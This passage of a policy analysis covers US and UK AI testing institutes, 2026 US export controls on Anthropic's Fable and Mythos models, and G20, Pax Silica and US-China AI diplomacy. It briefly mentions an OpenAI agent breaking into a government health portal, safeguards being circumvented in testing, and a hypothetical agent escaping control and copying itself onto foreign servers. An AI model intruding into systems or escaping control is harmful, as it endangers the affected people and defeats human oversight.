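On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a reported charter that names three vice-chairs: the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's under-secretary for research. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

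The Force has 120 days to report on subjects including AI risks and standards for advanced models. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. The reported charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would fill the largest gap in incident warnings, and the CAISSI staff are well suited to judge the reports.

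The place of CAISI's officials in this arrangement is unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP's article does not identify the office, so it may not be the Force, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry, though the article gives no example.

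Like CAISI, the Force has no authorisation from Congress, a point Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained about. The next president could therefore abolish it as easily as Trump created it.

### Bills to make it permanent

Several members of Congress want to make the centre's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would write it into law with $20 million a year. The bill would also order a study of whether to give the centre more powers and whether to move it out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within the department. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

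Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why the bill does not provide it. According to FedScoop, he withdrew an amendment for that sum because he could not yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. According to the Associated Press, $20 million would give the centre a quarter of UK AISI's budget, and $100 million would give it a larger budget than UK AISI's.

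The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise the full $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats thought the draft would override state AI laws too broadly, which left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

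Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might put that before safety. The centre could go to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, or to the State Department, which has diplomats. It could also go to the Pentagon, but that would probably make foreign partners more wary.

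The committee vote in June is the latest reported progress on H.R. 9363. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and if they do not before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Does the security mission help or hurt?

The institute's survival is the best evidence that its new mission helped. The administration had revoked Biden's AI order and mocked talk of AI safety, and could easily have closed the institute, but CAISI kept testing and gained three more developers. The science committee's unanimous vote suggests that Republicans and Democrats can both support tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

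It is less certain whether the mission improved access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements when the institute still had "safety" in its name. The other three may have signed because their models had become more capable, or because they wanted to avoid something stricter. Political support also hasn't produced much money so far.

Other countries have reasons to hesitate before making the US institute their coordination hub. Since June 2026 they have not been able to read its assessments of new models. Its mission includes promoting American products, some of which compete with theirs. And after Burns's removal, a director might be reluctant to report a finding that would embarrass the White House.

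CAISSI's problems are hard to blame on its security mission, given how the British institute works. UK AISI also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer reported that in September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Yet developers' published documents list the vulnerabilities UK AISI finds, and its staff advise other parts of government. The ban on publishing and the turnover of directors seem to damage CAISSI's reliability more than the security mission does, and the administration could end both without changing that mission.

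For now, other institutes can use American methods more safely than American conclusions, because they can try a method on their own models before adopting it but cannot check a result they are not allowed to see.

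## What happens when Washington controls access to the models?

Other institutes can try an American method on a new American model only if they are given access to the model. In 2026 the US government interfered with that access twice. In June it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Washington reversed both decisions within weeks, but it still has the means to restrict access in the same ways.

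### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. A week after the launch, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models beforehand, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

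On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

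The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had offered the company only verbal evidence when the order arrived.

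The order took the form of an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would grant the department the power it assumed in the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

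If the department's reading survives, UK AISI's testing over the internet is itself an export that Washington can license or refuse.

Washington may have wanted to withdraw the models from everyone, rather than just keep them from allies. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials reportedly wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw both models while they assessed the danger. A member of the Lords likewise argued that Washington had used the legislation available to it, and noted that American companies had lost access too. On this account, the order affected foreigners most because the government had an export law it could use but no law for stopping a release directly.

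| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations; other partners, including foreign ones, still waiting |

The number of foreign organisations affected is uncertain. Before the order, Anthropic had given hospitals, power companies and others in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the total at about 150 organisations, in countries including France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. It reports that they were using Mythos 5, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's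 "small number", so the figure may include users of an earlier version.

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable was offline for 19. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised American agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Washington therefore came out of the dispute with better access than before, while Anthropic's foreign Mythos partners were still waiting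 for access.

### "Trusted partners" at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* cites diplomats saying the partners might be countries or companies. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relaying a Bloomberg report, said they would have to pass a formal check that they posed no risk to national security.

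President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous these models could be, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He wanted the democracies' security agencies to work together directly, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, as reported in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was gentler, praising American efforts to make companies behave responsibly and saying that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models.

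The summit produced no agreement on the scheme. Britain had meanwhile asked for its own exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. When Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, the organisations Anthropic announced were all American.

The scheme would have met only some of a testing institute's needs. Most of the discussion was about letting hospitals, banks and governments use a finished model to find security flaws in their own networks. An institute needs the model earlier, preferably with its safeguards off, and has to be free to tell others what it finds. But it needs access for far fewer people, so a narrow exemption for testers might be easier to negotiate than a general one for users.

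### The September request

The second episode began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of testing a model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

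On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the White House made the request because the companies were American, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

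It is less clear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Politico took the missing model as a sign that Anthropic was complying. But Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before the report, and the press accounts do not date the request. Bloomberg's story in Business Standard says Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic may have been following an instruction, anticipating one or making its own choice. The official's claim of a standing policy is also hard to test. UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the policy only if American agencies had seen the model first.

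None of the accounts describes a legal order. But Anthropic had good reason to treat a request as more than a request, because Lutnick had kept the power to restore the June controls.

British officials played the matter down in public. A government statement called Britain "a world leader in AI security" and stressed its close work with Washington, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for a reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded. The next day he announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

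The government has not said what, if anything, it gave or accepted in return. The Bloomberg and Reuters reports published as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit) and *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) mention no written agreement, time limit or conditions. Access still depends on voluntary arrangements with the developers. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the change as permission for companies to give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. That leaves open whether British testers will get a model at the same time as American agencies or after them. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence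 of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. UK AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after its release, and it is unclear from accounts of the reversal whether the institute has received the model since.

### Why Washington wants to go first

The division of labour agreed at Bletchley partly supports the American position, because it left the testing of American models to Americans. The US government would also face most of the blame if one of those models did great harm.

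The security argument is stronger still. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Whoever has such a model first can use it to repair their own systems or to break into other people's. Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. An American official could reasonably want to fix similar flaws in US government systems before anyone else had a model that could find them. Wider access also makes theft of the model more likely.

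The September request also came at a tense moment. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA. Giving the home government a short head start then looks like ordinary caution.

This does not mean Britain has to wait until the Americans have finished. The quoted official did not criticize how UK AISI handles models. American agencies could patch their systems while a few dozen British testers worked under agreed security rules, unless officials thought the testers themselves were a danger.

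The order of testing matters because time is short. If American agencies used the full 30 days suggested in the June executive order and the developer then released the model on schedule, British testers would have no time. If both countries tested at the same time, each would have 30 days. A two-week British test that began after the American one would delay the release to day 44, and a developer racing its competitors would probably skip the British test rather than wait.

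### What allies lose

The June dispute shows why a second opinion is useful. The US government thought Fable's safeguards had a serious hole, while Anthropic thought the hole was trivial. The public learned only from Anthropic that CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". UK AISI had tested the same safeguards and had no stake in the dispute. If Washington alone sees a model before release, nobody outside the company and the US government can judge such a dispute in time.

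UK AISI's access has also let Britain prepare. After it tested Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on what to do. The minister who described this work to the Lords said that many basic precautions also help against the new capabilities. Companies need advance warning to take those precautions before a model is released.

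Incident reports present a similar problem. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Such a rule could help other countries a great deal, but only if the United States shares the reports with them.

The loss to British safety is limited, because UK AISI could not stop a release. A member of the Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both June models, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister neither disputed the claim nor confirmed the details.

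### Two permissions

A hub in London needs the developer's consent and Washington's tolerance to test a model. Either can be withdrawn without notice, and Washington can block access even when the developer consents. Developers also restrict access themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how companies increasingly control who gets a model in the name of security, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos before the US government stepped in. Even if Washington changed its policy, British testers might still not see every model.

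Replacing the hub with a mesh would not solve this. A mesh can survive the loss of one member, but a US ban on all foreigners would shut out every non-American member at once. Ten members and five American developers make 50 possible access arrangements, and the ban would remove 45 of them (9 × 5). Mythos 5.1 was a real example, since de Zoete's letter suggests that no other foreign institute could have tested it in Britain's place.

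Moving an international secretariat to San Francisco would not help either. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those who worked for Anthropic. A multinational testing team in the United States would have lost access too.

Other members would also need to know when the hub had lost access, and Britain has been reluctant to say. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell a member of Parliament which developers had shown UK AISI their latest models, saying that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the autumn, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. This discretion probably helps Britain's relations with companies and Washington. But an institute in Tokyo or Nairobi that relied on British tests could not tell whether silence about a model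 meant that UK AISI had found nothing or had never seen it.

Britain recovered its access quickly, but it had advantages few other countries could match: the best-funded institute in the world, a long intelligence partnership and ministers who could reach the White House. A hub in a smaller country would probably have waited longer to regain access.

### Putting access in writing

In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. This agreement between institutes did not prevent the September request, which came from a White House office that outranks the American institute.

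A useful agreement would have to bind the rest of the US government, above all the National Cyber Director and the officials who administer export controls. It could exempt named British testers from export licences, whatever their nationality. It could also let both countries test at the same time, require written reasons for any delay and set a date by which the delay must end. It should specify what UK AISI may tell the Network, or Britain would regain access to the models while the other members remained uninformed about them. In return, Britain could offer to give its findings to Washington first and to meet American security standards for the models.

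A full treaty would be harder to abandon than a memorandum, but also much harder to get. Britain waited twelve years for broad nuclear cooperation after Congress cut it off in 1946. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought it unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. A short bilateral agreement limited to testing looks more achievable, because it would not require the president to accept the worldwide rules he has called a "globalist scheme". He could still withdraw, but he would have to do so openly.

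### Testing together

Joint testing is the most direct answer to the American objection because US agencies would not have to wait for anyone. Their British colleagues would test the same version of the model alongside them, as the two institutes did in 2024.

That would be harder now that CAISI cannot publish its assessments and may do some of its testing in classified settings. If a joint team needed American approval for every sentence, it would add staff but not an independent judgment. The partners could avoid this by sharing the evidence and writing separate conclusions, as medicines regulators do. The American side would need a right to remove dangerous details, but not to change the conclusions.

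### A law for the British market

In the June debate, a peer asked the government to give UK AISI the legal power to delay or prevent launches in Britain. The minister declined, saying each industry's regulators were best placed to manage the risks.

 The minister declined, and said that the regulators of each industry were best placed to manage the risks.

Such a law would give developers a reason to cooperate that did not depend on goodwill. But they could face conflicting rules if Britain required a test before sale and the United States prohibited it. A company could then obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain. The law would keep the untested model off the British market, but it would not give UK AISI early access to it.

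A duty triggered by entering the British market has a larger gap, because it would never have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. A model can threaten British networks without being on sale in Britain, since someone who steals it, or an agent that escapes control, can attack from anywhere.

The duty would work better across a larger market. A developer could do without British customers for a few months much more easily than without both British and European ones. Macron's warning about lost sales would also matter more if many countries required the same test, since Washington would then have to weigh its head start against American companies' income.

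### Testing what is already on sale

UK AISI can examine a released model without asking Washington, unless the US government withdraws the model, as it did in June. Other institutes can do the same and compare results. Post-release tests also cover the version people use and can continue as the developer changes it.

Testing models after release is a good minimum for the Network, but it is a poor replacement for early access because it comes too late to give companies time to prepare. Testers with ordinary accounts also have to work with the safeguards on, and the developer's terms may forbid trying to break them. Restricted models such as Mythos may never be released to the public.

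Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should rely less on early access anyway. They suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted providers and study neglected problems, such as how to verify what AI agents have done and on whose behalf. Doing less testing before release would free staff for this. The work would make the institute useful to other countries even during a dispute with Washington, though they would not learn from it what the next model can do.

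Some British politicians and researchers would rather reduce Britain's dependence on American models. In the Lords, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model on that budget might serve hospitals or ministries well, but testing it would reveal little about the dangers of Mythos. A University of Surrey white paper describes competing directly with the United States and China as nearly impossible. The government is taking a different approach, spending £1.1 billion on AI hardware and £500 million on British AI companies. It hopes to make things that other countries cannot do without, which would give Britain something to bargain with the next time Washington cuts off access.

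## Is US diplomacy uniting or dividing international AI governance?

The disputes over Fable and Mythos concerned a few companies' models. In the autumn of 2026, the United States also reached three broader agreements on AI. In September, the G20, a group of large economies, backed American principles on regulation, and Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. In November, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The Network has no announced role in any of these agreements, although every member except Kenya joined at least one.

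### What the G20 agreed

Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would ask them not to build new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). On the second day of the meeting, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that every member had backed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American framework. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

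In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They also want members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The principles do not mention AI by name because they cover emerging technologies in general. A government could therefore back them and still seek legal powers for its AI institute by arguing that frontier models raise novel considerations.

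The United States asked G20 ministers to oppose new institutions, but they agreed only to a preference for existing rules. The difference matters because G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles at their summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December. The Next Web points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite its language when they act at home. Officials who rely on the press version will misstate what the ministers agreed.

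In a separate statement, the G20 ministers also gave the institutes some support by encouraging all members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what the Network does. An institute in any G20 country, including China, can cite that agreed goal when it asks its government for money. But under one of the principles, governments should weigh the downsides of delayed adoption, and a developer could use this to argue against any test that holds up a release.

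### Does agreeing to do little count as leadership?

It was a diplomatic success. Lutnick said getting every country to agree took an "enormous amount of work", and China and Russia rarely back American proposals on technology. There is also a serious argument for waiting to found new institutions, because they would be designed around a technology that nobody understands well and would be slow to correct. Cihon and colleagues similarly warned that a badly designed centre could block better ones.

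But the agreement required very little of anyone. Members can apply the principles flexibly, and the EU keeps its AI Act. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) interprets China's support as tactical, since both superpowers gain if nobody else restricts their developers. The first Basel agreement required more, since American and British regulators began with a rule that would cost their own banks money. The Carolina Principles require no such sacrifice from the United States, and other governments were already free to do most of what the principles call for.

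The consensus also hid disagreements. Canadian officials were expected to argue for balancing innovation and public safety, according to Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed to recent attacks by rogue AI models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The leading developers did not all ask for what the White House wanted either. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight at the same meeting, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted governments to regulate only "practical and actual harm".

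### Pax Silica

The main group the Trump administration has built is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of what AI needs, including minerals, chips, data centres and energy. American officials said they wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to pressure other countries. China, the obvious example, is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

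Pax Silica grew from a handful of signatories at the start to 26 by November. They include the EU, on whose behalf the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The June summit also produced a statement on AI policy with 35 signatories. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) expresses a desire for an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary who runs Pax Silica, said that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". When he spoke on 25 June, his government's order still barred every foreigner from two of Anthropic's models. When a reporter asked about the order, a State Department representative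 replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

On 15 November, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to a common understanding of two things that need protection. One is sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, that would give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The signatories plan working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

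- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

None of this is about testing models, though the last group might come close, depending on what its members decide to discuss. The signatories did not settle on a name for the technology, so they used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and added a footnote explaining that for some of them it means artificial intelligence.

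Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Network's remaining members, Canada, the EU, France and Kenya, were not among the first signatories. Helberg expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

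Brussels had objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*. The declaration provides no money and is not binding, so signing it would not oblige the EU to weaken the AI Act. The concern is probably that if the signatories leave "sensitive technologies" broadly defined, a working group could later decide in practice what Europe should restrict.

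### Talking to Beijing

The United States has also begun to discuss AI risks with China, which belongs to neither the Network nor Pax Silica. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

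The next meeting was in November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The week before the summit, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. Reuters' sources said the emergency mechanism for serious incidents, which Bessent had discussed with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in September, was not yet working. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, relays both reports. Until the mechanism works, the governments rely largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

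Bessent afterwards announced a result on a different subject, military AI. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a person involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to a later VOA report, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

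| Subject | What the two sides did | In writing? | Position in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September to establish it | Both governments announced it | Emergency mechanism not operational before Shenzhen |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Set it up in September | The White House announced it | Talks planned around the Shenzhen summit |
| Safety warnings and ways of testing | Planned to discuss them in Shenzhen | No agreed text reported | No result in Bessent's reported remarks of 20 November |
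| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | No | A spoken agreement |

An unwritten agreement can still be useful, particularly in a crisis, when each side wants to know what the other intends. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or that an officer presses a button at the start. Without a written text, each government could keep the promise as it understands it and accuse the other of breaking it.

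Competition continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

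### What the institutes could do for these talks

So far the talks seem to bypass the institutes. Bessent has spoken for the American side, and the accounts of September and November do not mention CAISSI, the renamed American institute. The Network's other nine members are not part of the talks either. If China warned the United States about an escaped AI agent, members such as Japan and Kenya would have to rely on one of the two governments to tell them.

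Yet the agenda includes a lot of work that treasury officials cannot do. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that it has lost control of an agent that is copying itself onto rented servers abroad. The American side would want to know which model it was, how it broke in and how to recognise it on a network. Evaluators would then have to test whether American models could do the same. It is also an evaluator's job to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to report.

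Sharing test methods would suit the institutes even better. Each country could run the same public benchmark on the same downloadable model and compare scores, as the Network did in its first exercise. The Network's guidance is public, so Chinese evaluators could start from it without joining. Neither side would have to reveal unreleased models or test questions about weapons. If their scores differed, they could check their settings and software for the cause before suspecting bad faith.

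US and Chinese evaluators face two obstacles to working together. Under its mission, CAISI treats Chinese models as an adversary's products, so its staff would be awkward partners for Chinese evaluators. Neither government will want to give the other its best methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. A first exchange would therefore have to be limited to ordinary abilities and general rules for running tests.

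As Fort expected, the United States and China are discussing incidents without anyone else. The other members need not object to private talks as long as useful warnings reach them. They could ask Washington to promise that CAISSI will send them a short technical notice whenever an incident might affect them. Some are also making their own arrangements. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to The Standard.

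### Whose rules?

VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It also reports that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but added, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

Trump's government rejects an international body with authority over American companies. But it has restricted AI severely when it wanted to, most obviously with its June order to Anthropic, and it has made agreements about AI with Xi. These positions are consistent if Washington will accept limits that it sets itself or negotiates directly with another government, but will resist limits set by an institution in which it has one vote among many.

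If that is right, the Network is fairly safe from American opposition because it cannot regulate anyone, while the objection would fully apply to a treaty body with a right to inspect developers. But this interpretation may assume more consistency than US policy has. The US government changed its position on foreign access to models twice in 2026, and Trump may have been addressing different audiences.

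### Counting the divisions

People who argue about fragmentation often mean different things by it, but three signs of it can be counted: conflicting rules, groups with separate memberships, and refusals to accept other countries' tests.

Rules conflict when a company cannot obey both governments. If the EU requires a test and the United States does not, there is no conflict, because a company can comply with both by running the test. By this measure, American diplomacy has caused little conflict so far. The Carolina Principles forbid nothing that the AI Act requires. The request to keep new models from UK AISI would have created a conflict only if British law had required a test before sale. The Next Web expects a subtler effect, in which a G20 consensus makes European enforcement look like an exception rather than a model for others.

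The Network's membership overlaps less with the ten signatories in San Francisco than with the group that signed the Seoul statement. The Network and the Seoul group share nine of the 12 members that belong to either, or 75%. The Network and the San Francisco signatories share six of 14, or 43%. If the four expected European signatories also signed, that overlap would fall slightly, to seven of 17, or 41%.

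Low overlap in membership does little harm while the two groups do different jobs. A country can compare tests in the Network and protect its chip supply through the other group, and the United States still belongs to the Network. Low overlap would become a problem if the proposed working group on AI security took up incident warnings or model testing. Canada, France and Kenya would then be outside a group doing the Network's work, while India and Israel would be inside it. The working groups are therefore worth watching, but low overlap does not yet prove that they have caused any division.

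American conduct looks worst on testing, where a government can refuse to accept another's results or stop it from testing at all. No Network member has formally rejected another's result, but none has promised to accept one. The United States interfered with foreign testing in June and September. Its restrictions on access were less serious than a permanent ban, but they affected the work that a coordinated system most needs. It has also kept CAISI's assessments of particular models unpublished. The plan to share testing methods with China suggests a more cooperative approach, though it had produced no announced result by 20 November.

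### A coalition or a withdrawal?

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, argues for leading by coalition. He calls Pax Silica the best-placed group for maintaining American leadership in technology. Its "hub-and-spoke model", which combines a common declaration with separate bilateral deals, lets Washington draw on whatever each partner does best. Bean accepts that the group has few tangible results. One is Pax Pass, a pilot project in Panama meant to speed up shipments of AI goods from trusted partners. He also admits that critics find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and that Canada and Mexico are missing.

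Pax Silica may be more useful for AI safety than its declarations suggest. Chips are among the few parts of AI that an inspector can count, and Pax Silica includes countries that are essential for making them. Japan supplies equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are a bottleneck in chip production. If governments ever agreed to track the chips used in the largest training runs, they would need these countries more than they would need most of the Network's members. Bean thinks the real-time data from Pax Pass could help enforce export controls on chips, and the same records could help inspectors. But China would not agree to join a system for keeping chips from it, and inspections that left out China would miss many of the developers that other governments worry about.

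Critics see the coalition as a substitute for common institutions. The United States refused to sign an international statement at the 2025 Paris AI summit, took no part in the Network's third testing exercise and then tried to persuade the G20 not to create new bodies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a political and material perimeter drawn by Washington, and argues that a fragmented Europe suits American interests. Helberg's statement at the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default" supports the suspicion that partners are partly customers.

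The United States has not left the Network, and "withdrawal" describes its policy on new institutions much better than its position there. Since giving up the Network's chair, it has put more visible diplomatic effort into the supply of AI than into joint testing. A coalition can supply chips and share warnings about theft, but its members still need someone to test a model to know whether it is safe.

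Bean warns that Pax Silica will fail to achieve its aims if partners do not receive clear benefits. Early access to American models would be an obvious benefit for governments with capable institutes, and it would cost less than a mine or a chip factory. The six countries that belong to both Pax Silica and the Network could ask for it through the working group on AI security. Their institutes could then test the models using the Network's published methods, so that Canada, France and Kenya could at least check how the testing was done.

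## Could another country or body be the centre?

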